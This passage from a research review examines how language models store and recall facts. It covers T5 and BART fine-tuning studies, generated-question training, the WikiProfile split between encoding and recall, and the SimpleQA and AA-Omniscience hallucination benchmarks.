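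Other changes that Roberts and colleagues tried had little effect or lowered scores. Further training on full Wikipedia articles with random masking made almost no difference. Pre-training T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone, for up to a trillion tokens, gave much lower scores. Roberts and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia is too small and the model overfitted. English Wikipedia has only a few billion words, so a trillion tokens means hundreds of passes over the same wording, which the biography experiments suggest is a poor way to teach a model facts it can recall. Fine-tuning on all three question sets at once provided twice as many pairs as Natural Questions alone, but raised the Natural Questions score by only 0.5 points and slightly lowered the other two.

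### Learning which words to mask

SSM treats all names alike, but quiz writers ask about some much more than others. Ye, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Strategically*, trained a small network to predict which phrase in a passage is the answer to a TriviaQA question, without showing it the question. In a passage about the publisher Jann Wenner, for instance, the right choice is "Rolling Stone". They used this network to choose the gaps in Wikipedia text, trained BART to fill them for 100,000 steps, and then fine-tuned it on questions. A follow-up by Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), *On the Influence of Masking Policies in Intermediate Pre-training*, added a comparison with BART's original masking. The TriviaQA scores are for the open split, averaged over three runs:

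| Extra pre-training on Wikipedia | BART-base, TriviaQA | BART-large, TriviaQA | BART-large, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| BART's original masking | 22.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| SSM | 23.6 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| Gaps learned from TriviaQA | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.3 |

For BART-large, as for T5, further training on Wikipedia text with the usual masking did not improve accuracy on TriviaQA, while salient span masking (SSM) did. SSM added only 2.0 points, compared with 8.7 for T5-11B on the same questions. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to BART's smaller size. Learning which spans to mask added another 0.9 points on TriviaQA. No method clearly helped on Natural Questions.

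One reason may be that pre-training contributes little to the Natural Questions score. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a BART-base model from random parameters, without pre-training, and it scored about 20% on the development questions. Pre-training added only 4 or 5 points. The model with random parameters could learn only from the training pairs. Its score is close to the 22.2 that Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel got on the test questions by copying the answer of the training question with the most similar words.

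The 2021 study has no breakdown by overlap, but its trials with very small training sets serve a similar purpose. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base on 0.1% and 1% of the TriviaQA training set, or roughly 80 and 800 pairs:

| Extra pre-training | 0.1% of pairs | 1% of pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 5.5 | 21.8 |
| SSM | 5.6 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| Gaps learned from TriviaQA | 6.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 |

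With 80 training pairs, hardly any test question can repeat a training question, so the gain from SSM must come from facts learned in pre-training. SSM adds 1.8 or 1.9 points in every column, which suggests that its gain with the full training set also comes mostly from better recall of such facts. The evidence for learned gaps is weaker, because the network that chose them had trained on answers from the full training set.

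In the same table, BART scores 16 points higher with the full set of training pairs than with 800, with or without SSM. Eight hundred examples should be enough to teach a model the form of a quiz answer, so much of the increase probably comes from training answers that recur in the test.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether BART could name the missing object when given a subject and a relation. After SSM, it scored 20.0% on relations that occurred in fine-tuning and 3.2% on relations that didn't. The new relations may have been harder, but the gap suggests that a model still needs practice with the type of question even after SSM.

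### Sixty-five million generated questions

If models mostly repeat their training pairs, one remedy is to give them far more pairs. For *PAQ*, short for "Probably Asked Questions", Lewis and colleagues generated them from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. A ranking model scored 21 million passages of 100 words by how likely people were to ask about them. The researchers kept the top 10 million.
2. Two programs picked possible answers from these passages. One took every named entity, and the other took the eight phrases that most resembled answers in Natural Questions.
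3. A BART-base model wrote questions to fit the answers, 279 million in all.
4. A version of FiD tried to answer each question by searching Wikipedia, without knowing which passage the question came from. The pair stayed only if FiD gave the same answer, which left 65 million.

The last step removes questions that make sense only beside their passage. To test it on part of the collection, the researchers answered each Natural Questions development question with the answer to the most similar generated question. Accuracy was 21.6% without filtering and 38.6% with it. A weaker filter, which gave the checking model the original passage, reached 28.3%. Of 50 remaining question-answer pairs that the researchers read, 16% confused the meaning of the answer. In one, the question is how many jerseys the basketball player Mitch Richmond has, and the answer is "2", which was his jersey number.

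Lewis and colleagues trained BART-large on these pairs and the ordinary training pairs for 70 passes, then fine-tuned it on the ordinary pairs alone. Its score rose from 26.5 to 32.7 on Natural Questions and from 26.7 to 33.2 on TriviaQA. The lookup system, which stores the pairs outside the model, scored 41.2 and 38.8. Here are the Natural Questions results by overlap, with a slightly better lookup system that had trained on both datasets:

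| System | All | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, ordinary pairs only | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| BART-large, with generated pairs | 32.7 | 69.8 | 22.2 | 7.5 |
| Lookup among generated pairs | 41.7 | 65.4 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Lookup, with a second model to re-rank the results | 47.3 | 73.5 | 39.7 | 26.0 |

Weighted by group size, repeated questions account for about 0.7 points of BART's improvement, new questions with familiar answers for 3.7, and questions with no overlap for 2.4. So nearly all of the improvement comes from questions that are new relative to the Natural Questions training set. But about 9% of the test questions appear word for word among the generated pairs, and when the lookup system answers correctly, the question it found is a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time. BART therefore learned more facts, but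 it learned many of them as question-answer pairs, and the trial doesn't show that it got better at recalling facts from ordinary text.

On questions with no overlap, BART gets about a third as many right as simple lookup does, and limited capacity could well be the reason. BART-large can store an estimated 0.8 billion bits, or about 12 bits for each of the 65 million pairs. That is enough to pick one answer out of about 4,000, but the real range of names and dates is far wider. The collection states many facts several times in different words, which somewhat reduces the amount the model must store. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a larger model might memorise more of the pairs, but they didn't train one.

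### Questions from web pages

Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), in *CCQA*, collected a similar number of pairs that people had written themselves. They searched web pages for tags that label questions and answers for search engines, and found about 130 million pairs, 60 million of them in English. Training on the English pairs before the usual fine-tuning mostly lowered the scores:

| Model | TriviaQA, without web pairs | TriviaQA, with | Natural Questions, without | Natural Questions, with |
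|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 21.0 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| T5-Base | 26.3 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 |
| BART-large | 28.7 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 22.9 |

The web pairs helped models that had no other fine-tuning. T5-Base's TriviaQA score rose from 5.5 to 7.2 under a lenient measure that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. The drop in accuracy after fine-tuning was smaller when Huber and colleagues trained BART to restore corrupted question-answer text instead of producing answers. BART-large then scored 27.8 on TriviaQA and 24.0 on Natural Questions.

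The PAQ questions cover facts from Wikipedia and follow the style of the benchmarks. The web pairs have answers averaging 57 words, and their largest sources include Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites) and a hotel website. BART evidently did not lack practice in answering questions. Extra pairs seem to help when they contain the facts needed for the test.

Before any change to its training, BART-large scores 24.3 on TriviaQA in Ye and colleagues' work, 26.7 in Lewis and colleagues' and 28.7 in Huber and colleagues'. This range is wider than the gain from SSM, so only comparisons within a study are informative. Results for models with no pre-training vary even more. Huber and colleagues got 0.75% on Natural Questions from a BART-large with random parameters, while Ye and colleagues got about 20% from the smaller version. A network that starts from random parameters can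 easily fail to learn under unsuitable settings, so the higher figure better indicates how much a model can learn from the question-answer pairs alone.

### Adding memory for facts

Two studies from 2022 gave T5 new parameters meant only for facts. In *Knowledge Prompts*, dos Santos, Dong and colleagues (2022) froze T5 and trained a separate set of parameters for each of 1.1 million people, places and things in Wikidata. The training task was to fill gaps such as "Germany capital ___". At test time, a program finds the names in the question and places the matching parameters in front of T5's input.

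With the added memory, T5-Base rose from 25.4 to 33.1 on EntityQuestions. T5-Small with the memory scored 30.8, above the 26.7 of the much larger T5-Large without it. On TriviaQA, T5-Base gained only one point, from 27.1 to 28.1. EntityQuestions also comes from Wikidata, so the memory had probably been trained on many of the facts in that test, yet T5-Base still got two thirds of the answers wrong. The method also partly resembles open-book systems, because a separate program selects which memory to use.

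Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers*, instead enlarged one of T5-Base's feed-forward layers. Such a layer works rather like a table of keys and values. It compares the incoming hidden state *h* with each key *k*, and adds up the values *v* in proportion to how strongly their keys respond:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_i f(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i + \sum_j f(h \cdot k'_j)\, v'_j$$

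Here *f* is the layer's activation function, the first sum is the original layer, and the second adds 3,072 new key-value pairs, which have about 5 million parameters in total. Dai and colleagues trained only the new pairs, using SSM on Wikipedia articles, and then fine-tuned the whole model on questions.

The score rose from 26.3 to 27.4 on Natural Questions and from 29.9 to 31.1 on WebQuestions. On HEAD-QA, a set of biomedical questions, it rose from 3.7 to 11.0, while T5-Large without the addition scored 5.0. HEAD-QA has only 436 test questions, so the gain was from 16 correct answers to 48. Dai and colleagues had also chosen the Wikipedia articles by searching with the datasets' questions, which made the training text unusually relevant.

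When Dai and colleagues let all the parameters change during the extra training, the question-answering scores were about the same (26.9, 31.9 and 11.0). They didn't try the extra training without the new key-value pairs, so the relevant text may account for the whole gain, and the results don't show that T5 had been short of room. Freezing the original parameters protected T5's other abilities. Its summarisation score stayed at 30.1 with those parameters frozen, but fell to 24.9 when all the parameters could change.

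### Writing a passage before the answer

BART answered more questions correctly about passages it had learned when Wang, Liu and Zhang trained it to write out the passage before answering. Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, tried a similar idea on a 530-billion-parameter model by changing only the prompt. The model writes a background passage for the question, then uses that passage to answer. It does this eight times, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

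| Given with the question | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 23.0 | 55.3 | 23.6 |
| One passage the model wrote | 29.5 | 56.3 | 28.3 |
| The passage for the most similar training question | 30.8 | 58.1 | 29.5 |
| The correct Wikipedia passage | 36.0 | 61.3 | 30.2 |
| Eight passages the model wrote, with a vote | 42.0 | 68.6 | 41.8 |

The score on TriviaQA rises from 55.3 to 68.6, but one written passage adds only a point, and elsewhere Su and colleagues' paper lists identical scores for one passage and no passage. Voting accounts for nearly all the rest of the rise, and the vote over eight passages even beats a single answer based on the correct passage. The paper doesn't test a vote over answers given without passages, so the rise is weaker evidence than it appears that the model knew far more than it could say directly.

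Overlap between the training and test questions may also inflate the method's scores. For each test question, the method puts the ten most similar training questions and their answers in the prompt. Su and colleagues intended these only as examples of the task, but about a third of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the prompt will often contain the answer. A model with 357 million parameters, using one passage that it wrote itself, scored 22.9, 28.5 and 26.2 on the three datasets. The system that copies the answer of the most similar training question scores 26.7, 28.9 and 26.4. The similar scores suggest that the small model was largely copying. Separate scores for questions with no overlap would show how much of the large model's gain also comes from copying.

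### Questions before documents

T5 trains on question-answer pairs after pre-training, when it has already stored its facts in whatever form it learned them. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite order on two Llama-2 models, using the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023. Most of this material was new to the models. The test questions were about 256 films, and the training questions came from articles about 1,720 other films.

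| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then training questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and training questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Training questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Training on the questions by themselves before the fifth of these procedures raised the 7B model's score further, to 48.1.

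Models are usually trained on articles first and questions afterwards. The 7B model trained in this order reached only 30.3% accuracy, even though it had learned to predict the articles almost perfectly. Mixing the test articles into the final stage gave 30.2%, so forgetting doesn't explain the low score. Giving more weight to the answer words in the articles didn't help either.

Jiang and colleagues believe that training on questions first teaches the model how people will ask for facts, so that it stores later facts in a way that suits those questions. The article on *Oppenheimer* includes the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", which doesn't name the film. A model that has already trained on questions about who edited a film may be more likely to link Lame to *Oppenheimer* when it trains on that sentence. This agrees with the biography experiments, in which mixing questions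 into pre-training let the model recall facts about other people.

The training set had no questions about the test films, so the gain can't come from repeated questions like those in Natural Questions. Jiang and colleagues didn't separate the results by whether the answers had appeared in training. But the 7B model still gained 13 points when the training questions were about subjects other than film, which should share fewer answers with the test questions.

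Including reading-comprehension questions in the original T5's pre-training did not obviously help. Before salient span masking (SSM), T5-11B scored 32.6 on Natural Questions, and T5.1.1-XXL, which was not pre-trained on such questions, scored 32.8. But the reading-comprehension questions came with passages, so T5 could learn to answer them from the text without recalling anything.

Training on questions after pre-training can hurt factual recall as well as help it. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that models can recall facts better without instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) than with it.

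### Rewriting the documents

Researchers can also change the training text without including the questions in it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their program, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each document. With the original document in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo then writes a new text about how each pair or group of three is related. For a mathematics textbook, a text might explain how vectors relate to linear spaces.

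EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens of text, 350 for every token in the original documents. Training Llama on this text improved its accuracy by 80% as much as giving it access to the documents when it answered. Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of generated text doubled. Plain training on the original documents was ineffective, a result that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats in its account of the method. Simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's text, and adding more of them soon brought little benefit.

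The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions, and the extra pre-training included no question-answer pairs from it, so the gain can't be due to memorised training questions. But choosing among given answers is easier than producing one, and the result doesn't show how the model would score by exact match. Someone also has to choose the documents in advance. Expanding all of T5's trillion training tokens at the same rate would produce 350 trillion tokens.

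## Tests of current models on rare facts

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 have far more parameters than fine-tuned T5 and BART. They were also trained on far more text, and then on many kinds of task besides question answering. Most can write out intermediate text before they answer, which researchers call "thinking". Because of these differences, their scores don't show how well QA fine-tuning works. They are still relevant to the explanations for T5's errors, because one newer test separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't produce.

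### WikiProfile

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured both kinds of failure in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Their test set, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

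Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model receives the article up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue the text. In the other, a question about the bassist replaces the unfinished sentence. Four more test recall without the article. Two are differently worded "direct" questions, which follow the order of the article by naming the band and asking for the bassist. Two are "reverse" questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four.

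Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. If *c* answers to a question *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is:

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c + i}$$

A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two encoding questions has a grade above 0.5, and as known only if all four recall questions do. So if a model completes the article correctly and names the bassist every time, but usually gives the wrong band for one of the reverse questions, the fact is encoded but not known. This standard for knowing a fact is much stricter than the "Known" category of Gekhman and colleagues, which required only one correct answer in 170 attempts.

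Calderon and colleagues tested encoding only without thinking, to give the model less chance to work out an answer from other facts. They tested recall both with and without it. Here are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts except in the last column:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way | Share of encoded facts known without thinking |
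|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95% to 98% of the facts in WikiProfile. They fail to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without thinking, and still fail to recall 11% or 12% with thinking. Most of their errors are therefore on facts they have stored.

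Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it encodes but not necessarily what it can recall. Results from Gemma, a family of Google models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, only partly support this, because the larger models are better at both storing facts and recalling them. Among encoded facts, the share known without thinking rises with model size from 6% to 47%. The share of all facts that are encoded but not known also rises, from 13% to about 32%, but mainly because the smallest model has encoded so little.

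Gemma 3 12B is the closest in size to T5-11B. It fails to encode about 35% of the facts, and without thinking it fails to recall another 40%. T5 is older and was trained differently, so its proportions could be quite different. But the result makes it likely that T5's errors also came from both kinds of failure, as the BART experiments with SQuAD passages suggested for a smaller model.

### Whether the definitions create the gap

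Passing at least one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each question, with or without the article, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 72% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's actual figures are 98% and 72%, so the definitions alone could produce a gap of this size even if the model answered equally well with and without the article.

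Using only the direct questions gives a fairer comparison, since the encoding questions also ask for the name that comes later in the article. GPT-5 answers both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it has encoded. It therefore misses 17% of encoded facts, about half the 35% it misses when it must also answer the reverse questions. Whether failures on the reverse questions should count depends on what it means to know a fact. Most people would expect someone who knows that Paterson co-founded Love and Money to answer a question from either direction.

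Two other checks support the main result. When Calderon and colleagues raised the required grade from 0.5 to 0.99, encoding in the strongest models stayed close to its maximum, so lucky samples can't explain the high encoding. Rewording a question made no significant difference to the results across 104 comparisons.

The article might help a model guess the answer. The text about Love and Money gives the band's city, its style and the names of three other members, which narrows down the possible bassists. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject facts whose answers were easy to guess from the text, and Gemma 3 1B scores only 14%, so the text alone reveals few answers. A larger model can make better use of the same clues because it knows more about related subjects. But guessing would have to be very common to change the conclusion. Even if a tenth of GPT-5's encoded facts were guesses,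 it would still have encoded about 86% of the facts, well above the 62% it knows without thinking.

The choice of facts is a more serious limitation. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models too. They used Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in pre-training, and took the facts from the opening paragraphs, which other websites often copy. A high rate of encoding for such facts doesn't show that current models have stored most facts of every kind.

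### Rare facts and popular facts

To compare rare and popular facts, Calderon and colleagues ranked the Wikipedia pages by number of visits. These are Gemini 3 Pro's results for the least and most visited fifths:

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts known without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts known with or without thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

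The difference is 5 points for encoding and 21 points for recall without thinking. Studies that measure only accuracy, such as Kandpal and colleagues' study using document counts, can't distinguish the two effects. A model like Gemini 3 Pro has trouble with rare Wikipedia facts mostly because of recall.

The recall gap is much larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models, but not in the three Gemma models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Failure to store rare facts is therefore still an important reason for low accuracy in models of about T5's size.

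Page visits are also only a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in pre-training text. A rarely visited page may describe a person many other documents mention, and a popular page may contain an obscure detail. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure to show a stronger pattern.

### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. According to Calderon and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues documented this in 2024 as "the reversal curse". In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The difference remained when the researchers compared answers of the same type, such as people with people, and when they included facts the models hadn't encoded.

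A likely reason is that a next-token model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. If an article names Love and Money before Bobby Paterson, training raises the probability of Paterson given the band. In ordinary probability theory, that would also raise the probability of the band given Paterson:

$$p(\text{band} \mid \text{Paterson}) = \frac{p(\text{Paterson} \mid \text{band})\; p(\text{band})}{p(\text{Paterson})}$$

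But the model calculates the two probabilities separately, and nothing in its training forces them to agree. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in their biography experiments, where models linked a fact to whatever text came before it. T5 and BART should have less of this problem, since they learn by filling gaps and a gap can cover either name. Calderon and colleagues tested no models of that kind, so this is only a prediction.

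The disadvantage on reverse questions disappears when the questions are multiple-choice. Nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice result shows that the fact is usually somewhere in the model's parameters, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for many of these errors. But a one-way link would be enough to produce this result. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can go from the band to Paterson, which is the direction it learned. It could do the same for the other options and reject the bands that lead to different bassists.

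### Thinking as an aid to recall

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that are encoded but not known directly, but only 5% to 20% of facts that are not encoded. Any improvement is surprising, because each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for instance by combining Oasis's home city with the history of Manchester's music clubs to find where the band first played. Or it might help the model recall a stored fact by producing text that resembles the context in which it learned the fact.

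More varied answers can't be the main reason thinking helps. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5, thinking also raised the share of questions they answered correctly almost every time, whereas random variation would lower it. The low success rate on unencoded facts suggests that thinking helps through recall rather than inference, but this evidence is weaker, because a model that has never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer the answer.

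Prompting a model to reason step by step doesn't have the same effect. It made the three larger Gemma models more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less consistent. Training may therefore have taught models such as GPT-5 to use their intermediate text in a way that Gemma can't. But the models also differ in size and many other respects, so the difference may have another cause.

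*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al., 2026) reports two ways that thinking helps, according to Calderon and colleagues. Related facts in the model's own text prime the answer, and the extra tokens provide more computation. Priming is consistent with the earlier experiment in which BART did better when it wrote out the passage before its answer.

Calderon and colleagues report that thinking adds more points where direct recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gains 20.1 points on encoded facts from the least visited pages and 11.3 on those from the most visited. But the model also misses more of the rare facts without thinking, and thinking recovers a smaller share of those misses, 55% compared with 73% for popular facts.

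### Knowledge inside the model

Other researchers look in a model's hidden states for facts that it encodes but doesn't express in its answers. Calderon and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Inside-Out* and *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, as work on this "hidden knowledge". The approach resembles the biography experiments, in which classifiers could identify a person's employer from the model's internal state.

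These methods need access to the model's internals, which companies don't give outsiders for models such as GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues also consider it an open question how reliably the methods show that a model has encoded a fact. WikiProfile tests the same idea using only the model's answers. Calderon and colleagues think some apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts a model can state in the right context but not in reply to a bare question.

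Hidden states and article completion may reveal different facts. Hidden states might distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when the model is given both, just as the models in WikiProfile recognised reverse answers in multiple choice. But there may be no prompt that gets the model to produce the answer by itself. Completing the article is therefore more direct evidence that the model can produce a stored fact.

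### SimpleQA and the problem of declined questions

OpenAI's SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and Google's SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection of 1,000 of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, explains in *SimpleQA Verified* that people wrote the original questions and that OpenAI chose ones that were difficult for GPT-4. Part of the set was also filtered against three later models. Google then removed very similar questions, balanced the topics and corrected the answers. The questions are therefore harder than a random sample of facts, so a model's accuracy on them doesn't measure the share of all facts it knows.

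Google's score combines two quantities: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. With *N* questions, *A* attempts and *C* correct answers, their harmonic mean is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

A model that attempts 600 of the 1,000 questions and gets 450 right scores 56.3, although its accuracy is 45%. If it attempted the other 400 and got 50 right, its accuracy would rise to 50% but its score would fall to 50.

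When Google introduced the test in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.6. That result predates the models of 2026, so it doesn't show how difficult the questions are for them.

Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, which scores a declined question the same as a wrong answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore could not have scored above 18%, even if it could have answered more of the questions correctly. In August 2026, Epoch AI retired its earlier scores and began telling models that there is no penalty for guessing. The average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

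Test questions can also leak into training data, as they did for T5. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to measure both a model's factual knowledge and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing, the same incentive Kalai and colleagues described. The first version had 6,000 questions in six broad fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

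If *C* answers are correct, *W* are wrong, *P* are partly correct, and the model declines *D* questions, the two main measures are:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{C - W}{C + W + P + D}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W + P + D}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it doesn't get right. Fine-tuned T5 always answers, so its rate would be close to 100%. Guessing raises the net score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

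When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored slightly above zero. They therefore can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly, since a model with 60% correct would have a net score of at least 20 even if all its other answers were wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second- and third-highest accuracy, and both encode at least 95% of the facts in WikiProfile. AA-Omniscience has no encoding questions, so its scores don't show whether the models failed to store these more specialised facts or failed to recall them. The finding that recall is the main problem may not apply to such questions.

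Scores have risen quickly since then. These results are for three successive versions of Claude Fable, Anthropic's leading model. The final column for Fable 5.2 comes from its rounded accuracy and net score, so it is approximate:

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% |
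| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but also answered more often when it was wrong, so its net score matched Fable 5's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score, 67.

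The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on v1.1, which makes Fable 5.2's 79% more impressive. However, these models run with a "fallback", which passes questions flagged for safety to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific questions.

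Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, meaning that they give a wrong answer to four of every 100 questions they don't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall improvement to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Carbon at high effort first on AA-Omniscience in October, before Fable 5.2 appeared.

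A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate, 8%. Accuracy, however, rises strongly with size among models whose parameters are public, as Artificial Analysis observed in June 2026. This agrees with Li's results on obscure questions. The correlation doesn't show whether larger models store more facts or recall them better, but larger models in the Gemma family do both.

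### Which tests are largely solved

The leading models have largely solved the encoding part of WikiProfile. Their recall is less complete, although Gemini 3 Pro with thinking answers all four questions correctly for about 87% of the facts. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the most accurate model answers about four in five questions correctly. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining more than half the time. Gemini 4 avoids most wrong answers by declining.

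These tests cover other kinds of rare knowledge less well. Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which models did well on standard bar-exam questions but invented answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. In another study they cite, models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. Current models may well do better, since those studies mostly used older ones. But AA-Omniscience is in English and draws on academic and industry sources, and WikiProfile uses only Wikipedia, so high scores on them don't show how accurately a model answers questions about facts recorded mainly in other languages or in local documents.
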